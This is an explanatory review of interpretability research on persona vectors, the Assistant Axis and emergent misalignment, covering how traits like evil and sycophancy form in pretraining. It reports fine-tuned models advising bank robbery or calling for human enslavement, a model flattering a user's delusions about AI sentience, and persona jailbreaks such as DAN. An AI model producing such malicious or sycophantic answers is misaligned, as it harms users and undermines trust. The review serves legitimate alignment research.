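- One wrong claim attributed to sources of high and low standing, to the user, and to nobody, with certainty held constant and some ranks irrelevant to the question.
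- Source and user directions from both models, which the researchers would remove and add in each, alongside random directions of the same size.

Olmo 3's last checkpoint before midtraining would be the best base model to use, because it comes before the added instruction data.

If models inherit deference to sources from pretraining, the direction that represents the source should already affect the base model's answers. On the middle view, this direction would distinguish a physician from a student in the base model but would affect answers only after post-training.

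## How persona directions form in pretraining and carry over

Researchers have extracted directions for character traits from base models and tried them in the assistants trained from those models. This covers much of the test that is missing for authority. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona.

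### Extracting a persona vector

The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which studied three main traits in instruction-tuned models: evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which means confidently making things up. For each trait, a language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for the trait and one forbidding it, and questions that could bring the trait out. One question for evil asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model being studied answers under both kinds of prompt, and another language model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The persona vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that don't, with activations taken at one layer and averaged over all the tokens of each answer. The refusal direction is instead computed from activations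 at the template markers before an answer begins.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt that brings out a trait shifts activations along that trait's vector before the model starts to answer, and that fine-tuning that strengthens the trait tends to shift them the same way. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report a similar relationship in models they fine-tuned on answers written in character, where larger shifts along the evil vector went with more evil answers. So activations along these vectors vary with behaviour even when nobody is steering the model.

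The method can miss a trait the model represents, because it needs examples of the model showing that trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two post-trained models. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, refused to write any evil answers, so there was nothing to average. They then added an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, and it worked. Failure to extract a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the direction.

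Vectors extracted from a finished assistant also can't show when in training they formed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, finds persona structure in a post-trained model before any further fine-tuning, but doesn't establish which earlier stage produced it.

### Persona vectors at 17 checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens into training to the end at about 6.1 trillion. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person, as either malicious or kind, and gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They kept only continuations that scored above 50 for both coherence and the intended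 trait.

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to use. By 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract vectors for every trait but humour, and adding each vector to the same checkpoint strengthened its trait. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by saying he would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, the model wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

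The table shows how many points steering added to the trait score at several stages, always using the vector from the model being steered.

| Trait | First usable checkpoint | Final base model | SFT | DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 9.7 | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 12.1 | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 16.9 | 38.1 | 2.5 (not significant) | 17.8 | 20.6 |
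| Humorous | 1.2 (not significant) | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Humour came later than the other traits and stayed weak throughout pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is common and simple in online text, while humour takes more skill with language. The effects for the other traits didn't rise steadily. The effect for sycophancy rose from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion, then fell to 14 at 3 trillion, and several early values were not statistically significant. Much of this movement may be noise, since each trait had only 20 test prompts.

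Random vectors of the same size had little effect, as did vectors built from the same answers with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result rules out the possibility that a vector built from any two groups of continuations would have worked. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls.

The controls don't show that an early vector represents the trait in its name. In one early sycophancy example, the prompt asked how Alex would assess an overly optimistic plan. The steered model wrote that Alex "had the greatest potential for achievement", and the judge scored this 77 out of 100, even though Alex receives the praise instead of giving it. The early vector may partly represent a cheerful tone, which was also a problem for Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction.

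The vectors kept changing direction after they first became usable. Their cosine similarity with the final base model's vectors rose from about 0.3 at the earliest usable checkpoint, with the largest changes early in training. Harm done for pleasure also became more common in the evil answers as training went on.

Even at one checkpoint, the vector for a trait depends on how researchers elicit it, so a cosine of 0.3 is not as low as it sounds. At the end of pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more evil in all three formats (one of the nine results fell just short of significance). "Evil" in this model is therefore better described as several related directions than as one. Some of the apparent drift during pretraining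 could occur because the model writes different kinds of evil answers at different checkpoints.

### How much carries over to the assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the base model's vectors to the finished assistant, which answered in its normal chat format. They report that vectors from very early in pretraining still work there. But the earliest vectors had statistically significant effects only for evil and sycophancy, and these were much smaller than the effects of the assistant's own vectors, as the increases in trait score show:

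| Trait | Earliest usable vector | Final base model's vector | Assistant's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.09 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 0.8 (not significant) | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The earliest evil vector raised the assistant's score by less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. The vectors for impoliteness had no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through training. Sycophancy is the best evidence that persona directions form early, because its earliest vector had about two-thirds the effect of the vector from the final base model.

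The low cosine may explain part of this weakness, since only about 0.3 of a push along the early vector lies along the final one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran their random and shuffled controls on base checkpoints, so it is unclear how much a random push would move the assistant.

Vectors from the end of pretraining carry over much better. The final base model's evil vector has more than half the effect of the assistant's own, and its sycophancy vector has about a third. The impolite vectors are harder to compare because the base model's was added at a later layer and a higher strength. The base model's vectors come from text about a fictional man called Alex, yet they change how the assistant itself answers a user, as the selection view would predict.

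Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study with Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model. Persona vectors were already present at its first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The sycophancy vector from the final base model raised the instruction-tuned model's sycophancy score by 29.8 points, while the one from the first checkpoint had no significant effect. The evil vectors transferred poorly at every stage, adding 2.6 points at the first checkpoint and 4.5 at the last, even though the early vectors were applied at twice the strength. The early appearance of persona vectors replicates well, but how far they transfer varies with the model and the trait.

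### What happens at each stage of post-training

SFT nearly eliminated the effect of steering towards impoliteness, perhaps because the training examples are uniformly polite. The effects of steering towards evil and sycophancy fell during DPO, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses personas mainly at this stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changed these effects less.

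But the drop at DPO follows a large rise at SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise to vectors being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. After DPO, steering towards evil was about as effective as in the final base model, and steering towards sycophancy was more effective. Steering towards impoliteness instead became easier at DPO.

These scores also measure how much steering changes the model's behavior, not how the model behaves without steering. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3 scored slightly higher on all three measures of sycophancy after preference training with DPO than before it. Steering towards flattery has less room to change a model that already flatters more, so a smaller steering effect doesn't necessarily mean that DPO made the model less sycophantic.

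### What steering can't show about inheritance

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that post-training brings out existing personas rather than creating them. The results show that vectors from pretraining can still steer the finished assistant, but not that its ordinary behaviour depends on them.

Suppose that later layers produce a flattering answer whenever either of two coordinates exceeds 4 (the numbers here are invented). In the base model, flattering characters in stories raise the first coordinate. Post-training then teaches the assistant to flatter users by raising the second, so its activation before a flattering answer is (0, 6). Adding 5 units of the base model's flattery direction to a neutral activation of (0, 0) gives (5, 0), and the assistant flatters, so the direction transfers. But removing that direction from (0, 6) leaves the activation unchanged,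 and the assistant still flatters. In this example, post-training added the mechanism that produces the assistant's flattery and left the old one in place.

Du and colleagues both added and ablated refusal directions, and found that a direction from the base model could produce refusals in a post-trained model even when ablating it removed none. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors but didn't ablate them, so their experiments can't distinguish this case from one where the post-trained model truly inherits the base model's direction.

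There is also a more general reason why steering can't identify the direction a model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set it out mathematically. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the model's output scores $o$ change approximately linearly:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each output score responds to small changes in the activation. If some vector $n$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jn = 0$, then

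$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

Steering with $v + n$ therefore has the same effect as steering with $v$, although the two may point in quite different directions. If such an $n$ exists, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which of them it uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this in two instruction-tuned models by extracting vectors for five traits in two ways. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either vector led to similar trait scores. This experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. That is a concern for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since largely opposite vectors should usually have opposite effects. The algebra, however, holds only for small pushes, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' pushes were mostly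 around half the length of an activation.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector built to reduce sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In Gemma 2 27B, which gave sycophantic answers 59.7% of the time, the targeted vector lowered the rate by 8.9 percentage points, the sceptic vector by 9.6 and the judge vector by 9.3. In Qwen 3 32B, the targeted vector lowered it by 20.9 points and the sceptic vector by 18.1. The role vectors probably overlap somewhat with the targeted one. Still, if several vectors can change sycophancy about equally, changing the assistant's sycophancy with a vector from the base model isn't enough to show that the assistant inherited its sycophancy along that vector.

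Better evidence would come from ablating the base model's sycophancy vector in the assistant and measuring how often the assistant flatters users without steering. Researchers could also check whether the assistant's activations move along the base model's vector when it flatters someone in an ordinary conversation, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues did with vectors from the assistant.

### The Assistant Axis

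A persona vector represents one trait, but an assistant has many. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the whole character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and whale. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, and answered the same questions as its normal self. After discarding answers in which the model didn't take on the role, they averaged the activations for each role and computed

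$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r$$

where $R$ is the set of roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI.

This vector is close to the main axis along which the roles differ, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The default Assistant is almost at one end of that axis and nearer the middle of the other axes. The human roles most similar to the Assistant include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. Consultants, analysts and reviewers are also at its end of the axis, while bards, tricksters, hermits and ghosts are at the opposite end.

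When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant, the models more readily took on whatever role the prompt described. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

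### The same axis in base models

Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the axis predates post-training. In one, they gave the Gemma base model the answers that the instruction-tuned version had written in each role, and recomputed the main axes of variation. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned model. Because the base model was only reading these answers, the match shows that both versions represent the same text similarly, but it is little evidence of whether the base model would write in those roles itself.

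In the other, more informative test, they extracted the axis from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models more often described speakers in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and less often speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

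In the base models, the axis is already linked to helpful people, though not specifically to an AI. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits mainly from these human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Because the experiment applied a direction from the post-trained models to the base models, it doesn't show that the base models would use that direction without steering. The axis also seems to combine several traits, since steering made Gemma's speakers less outgoing and less anxious but made Llama's less creative and less curious.

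### Drifting away from the Assistant

Models also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but it predicted the change from the previous turn poorly.

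Drift away from the Assistant affects both refusal and sycophancy. The further a model had moved from the Assistant after playing a role, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a model complied more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. In one long conversation, Qwen called a user with growing delusions about AI sentience a pioneer, even after the user said their family was worried.

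To test whether the drift causes such answers, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the activation's component along the axis:

$$h' = h - \hat{a}\,\min(h \cdot \hat{a} - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the component is 2, the cap adds 3 units along the unit vector $\hat{a}$. If the component is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, with no loss on tests of ability. In a replay of the conversation about AI sentience, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusions.

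Capping gives better evidence that behaviour depends on a direction than adding a persona vector to a neutral answer does, because it reverses a shift that happened without steering. But the axis came from the assistant models. Capping along an axis extracted entirely from the base model would test more directly whether assistants inherit the direction from pretraining.

### Whether the Assistant is one character among many

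If post-training only selects a character, the Assistant should have no special status among the characters a model can play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with SAE features in Gemma 3 4B. The study compared the model answering as itself, playing one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing stories about characters.

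In one experiment, a few features brought out the Assistant when added, for example by making a character comment on how it would play its part. In the middle and later layers, these features were active when the model played a role but absent when it wrote a story. The model therefore seems to keep something of the Assistant when it plays a dog, but not when it writes a story about one. Only five such features turned up in the middle layer and two in the later one, so there is very little evidence for this difference. The model was also post-trained, and the experiment can't show when the features formed.

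*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports another sign that the Assistant persona has special status. G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct play various characters and asked it whether it had written particular one-sentence news summaries. For distinctive characters such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of the answer was usually how much more predictable the text was under that character than under the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters as the baseline instead of the Assistant, and none worked as consistently.

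These are correlations in a single model, and the mechanism behind them is unknown. However, G. also cites experiments in which post-trained models, unlike base models, could recognise when they were generating their own text. If those results are correct, post-training does more than select among existing characters, even if it builds the Assistant's kindness and professionalism from traits that the base model already represents.

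## Where the features behind emergent misalignment come from

Persona vectors change a model's character only while a researcher is adding them. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect by accident, as in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and advocated enslaving humans.

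Programs with security holes contain nothing about enslaving people, so the fine-tuning examples can't have supplied the content of those answers. That content must have come from earlier training, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce it. On the selection view, fine-tuning brought out a malicious character that the model had learned from human text. But the effects of a change to the weights could also spread from code to other subjects without involving a character.

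### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct ones didn't. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

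The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it isn't simply the loss of that training. It appeared again when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character people ask chatbots to play in order to get around their restrictions.

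To find that representation, they used model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the post-trained model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning raised their average activity on 44 test prompts. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most increased misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

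They call the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

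In a public collection of web text, the feature was most active on speech by morally questionable people. In one passage, two wartime airmen laugh about firing on mansions. Another is a mock history that cheerfully describes Texas bringing back slavery. A third passage, a news report about an award for sexist remarks, has no such narrator, so "persona" describes some of these texts better than others. In chat data, the feature was most active on offensive requests and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character.

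Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice. This makes sense, because people who write deliberately terrible advice are often joking. Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, along with its other habits, which is much the same mechanism as in the Bayesian version of the selection view.

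Because the SAE learned its features from the base model, the toxic persona direction probably formed before post-training. But an SAE trained this way has no feature dedicated to anything that first formed during fine-tuning, so researchers using this method would have traced the change to something older either way. The toxic persona also explains only part of the behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviour.

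### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on either the helpful or the subtly harmful version of answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written about medicine, law or security. They then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after training on harmful answers, compared with at most 0.5% after training on helpful ones.

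For each SAE feature $i$, Vetter and colleagues computed

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{helpful}}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activity on 44 prompts after each kind of fine-tuning. Comparing the two fine-tuned models, instead of comparing one with the original, cancels changes that come from the subject. A feature for medical vocabulary should rise about equally in both.

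Most of the 200 features whose activity rose most had no obvious connection with alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or the structure of a prompt. Among the features that did relate to alignment, the same themes appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The reduced activity of the assistant-identity features fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models comply with more harmful requests as they drift away from the Assistant persona.

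Vetter and colleagues then steered with about 30 features per model, and a fifth of them caused misalignment in models trained on helpful answers. The most powerful was a Gemma 3 feature for requests that the assistant become uncensored or evil. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning. Other features produced different kinds of misalignment, and with one, Gemma 2 answered "One world, one people, all worshipping me". In Qwen, the most powerful feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than fine-tuning on any of the three harmful datasets did.

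Steering could also undo the misalignment. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from models trained on harmful medical advice.

| Model | Feature, by its label | Intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | subtracted | 35.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | subtracted | 27.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty | added | 27.5 | 1.3 |
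| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | added | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety and consent warnings | added | 20.7 | 2.5 |

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same top 200. The highest rates of misaligned answers these features produced averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2–5% for the features chosen by label. They report these figures for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, but not for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

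The 62% figure shows that the direction can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning produces it the same way. The increase in a feature's activity during fine-tuning didn't predict how well the feature steered the model, and the Gemma 3 feature ranked only between 87th and 120th by that increase, depending on the dataset. Subtracting a feature is better evidence because it acts on misalignment that fine-tuning has already produced. But subtracting this one from the model trained on harmful legal advice reduced misaligned answers only from 25% to 16%, so fine-tuning evidently causes misalignment in other ways too.

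Vetter and colleagues conclude that the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but they could still have formed during post-training. Earlier work trained the Llama and Qwen SAEs on the instruction-tuned models, partly on chat text. A feature for jailbreaks could have formed when developers taught the model to resist them. The SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model is better evidence of whether the features existed before post-training.

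### Searching a million web documents

If these features formed in pretraining, some of the text that shaped them should still activate them. Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics, from Dolma 3, the collection used to pretrain Olmo 3. They ran the documents through the models and, for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

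For many features, the top 1,000 documents were about villains, often descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. Others were about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. The documents for sarcasm features had little in common except their tone, and for some of these features no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the documents. Many came from blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality. Some of what makes a model misaligned may therefore come from a way of writing rather than from harmful subject matter.

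To check the match between documents and features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one feature at a time. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 features whose activity increased most. Training on the documents therefore shifts the models in roughly the expected direction.

But none of the four models is an Olmo model, so Dolma 3 is only a proxy for their pretraining data. Their developers haven't published that data, and nobody outside those companies knows whether it included a given document. It probably contains similar pages, since it also draws heavily on web crawls. Sampling topics equally gives rare ones more weight than they have on the web, so the search can't show how much villainous text a model was trained on.

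A document that activates a feature also may not have helped create it. For example, a feature that a model learned from crime novels would still respond to a fan page about a villain. To determine which documents created the feature, Vetter and colleagues would have had to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford to do.

Another weak point is that Vetter and colleagues chose features whose machine-written labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, deception or mockery. Choosing features this way makes the search likely to lead to documents with villainous content. The chosen features did cause misalignment more often than those in the random control, which partly addresses this concern. But a label can still misdescribe what a feature responds to. One Gemma 3 feature is most active on common function words, but it was labeled "taboo content framing" because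 it makes words such as "immoral" and "slavery" more likely.

### Why the documents themselves don't cause misalignment

If training on text about villains gave the model its malicious character, training on that text again might bring the character out. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for three of the features. They had a language model write a question that each document could answer, filtered the pairs for quality and harmful content, and kept the best 1,000. In one version, GPT-4o mini only cleaned up the human-written text. In another, it wrote an entirely new question and answer inspired by the document. They made similar datasets from randomly chosen documents.

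The table shows the percentage of misaligned and incoherent answers after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched documents, human-written | 2.3 | 73.3 | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Matched documents, synthetic answers | 6.3 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Random documents, human-written | 3.8 | 66.3 | 1.7 | 37.1 |
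| Random documents, synthetic answers | 3.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Training on the human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic answers based on them did. Synthetic answers based on documents for a Gemma 3 feature also misaligned Gemma 2, so the effect isn't specific to one model. The documents' content also mattered. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high after training on synthetic answers from matched documents as after training on those from random documents. That estimate comes from repeated answers to eight questions by single fine-tuned models, so it is less certain than an estimate from the same number of independent answers.

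This counts against the simplest account, in which any exposure to villains strengthens a villainous persona. But human-written text failed to cause misalignment partly because of how misalignment was measured, since an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, about 7% were misaligned after training on the matched human documents and 3% after the random ones, which looks more like an effect of content. But in Gemma 2 the rates were 9% for matched documents and 11% for random ones, which looks like general damage from training an assistant on raw web prose.

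Wang and colleagues saw similar damage when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. Misalignment and incoherence rose together within five to ten training steps. Among models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on flawed data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than training on good data, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. When GPT-4o reworded some of the human answers, often almost imperceptibly, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on text unlike the model's own disrupts the model, and that some of its garbled answers happen to look malicious.

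The documents may fail for another reason, which the selection view could accommodate. A decent assistant could write a fan page about a villain, so using the page as the assistant's answer is weak evidence that the assistant is villainous. A harmful reply to someone's question is much stronger evidence about the character who gives it. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. That would also fit the middle view, since the concept would be inherited and its connection to the assistant would be new.

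Their experiment doesn't separate this from an effect of machine-written phrasing, because the synthetic answers changed both the form of the text and its author. A better test would use harmful answers that people wrote to real questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came close in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so human-written text can apparently cause it too. The most upvoted answers also caused it, but less strongly. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to produce a malicious persona, so part of the effect is probably the loss of safe behaviour that fine-tuning on almost anything can cause.

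### Explanations without a persona

A model could become broadly misaligned without representing a character. Suppose its tendency to give a bad answer is $b = w \cdot x$, where the first coordinate of $x$ is 1 for any request for advice and the second is 1 if the request is medical. Training on bad medical advice requires $b = 1$ when $x = (1, 1)$. Starting from $w = (0, 0)$, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$. A request for financial advice, $x = (1, 0)$, then gives $b = 0.5$, although none of the training examples were about finance.

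The weights (0, 1) would fit the training data equally well without changing the financial advice. But they are further from the starting point, at a distance of 1 instead of 0.71. Nothing in the data favours them either, though adding good financial answers would change that. So training may arrive at the broad solution because it is easier to reach.

Some evidence from real models fits this. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar directions, within a shared low-dimensional subspace. Models with weights partway between those of two such fine-tuned models remain harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger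 test sets, the best such run scored only about 4 points higher out of 100. A broad solution is therefore hard to avoid, at least with their method, but the shared solution could itself be a persona.

The example also implies that misalignment should spread most to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 822 user prompts and 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. They measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation for the training prompts, using the model before harmful fine-tuning. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07.

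Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for individual prompts. In the three advice datasets, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where it wasn't strongly related to closeness.

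They also found that changing a dataset's format while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions, reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. In Olmo 3.1, the misalignment direction after medical training had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction after financial training, but −0.04 with the direction after insecure-code training. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction in the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

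This is a problem for the idea that every harmful dataset strengthens one misalignment direction, but less so for the idea of a shared persona feature, because a difference of means mixes everything that changed. For example, the directions (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), where the first coordinate is malice and the others are format, contain the same amount of malice but have a cosine of only 0.04. Steering against Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in models trained on code as well as on advice. But a shared component can't easily explain why ablation made the medical model worse.

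Li and colleagues' most direct argument against a persona is a comparison between fine-tuned models and models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. But in one of the four, Olmo 3.1, the correlation was about as strong with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

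The comparison is evidence against a complete switch of character, in which the model becomes evil whatever the prompt. But the model could also have learned to play a malicious character mainly in situations like those in the training data, and the effect of distance would then look the same. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the average harm score varied by 52 to 74 points depending on the tokens. Neither account easily explains this result, because distance from the training data didn't predict the changes and a stable character shouldn't be so sensitive to meaningless text.

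Other findings make a single malicious persona a less likely explanation for emergent misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on unusual aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content. About 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, similar to rates that others have found with insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. This variety could come from several personas or from several mechanisms unrelated to personas.

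The speed at which misalignment disappears is also ambiguous evidence. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, as one might expect if the model were switching back to a familiar character. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers.

Emergent misalignment seems to be more than a return to the base model's ordinary behaviour after harmful fine-tuning strips away post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmful the fine-tuned and base models were on each question. The correlation was only about 0.3, and the average scores usually differed. Some of the gap may be due to the plain question-and-answer format they used to query the base model.

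The accounts without a persona explain well how far misalignment spreads, but not why a model trained on bad code talks about ruling the world. The invented example assumed that all bad answers share one scale. For a real model to treat a security hole and a plan to enslave people as similar, it must already represent something they have in common, which it could plausibly have learned from human writing about malicious people.

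The best evidence that emergent misalignment involves the speaker's character is that training on insecure code stops causing it when the user explicitly asks for such code, because providing it then doesn't suggest bad intentions. Closeness to the test questions could still play a part, because the explicit request also changes the prompt's activation, and Li and colleagues didn't test that case. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the explicit and ordinary requests equally close to the test questions. If only the ordinary requests still caused misalignment, closeness alone couldn't explain the difference.

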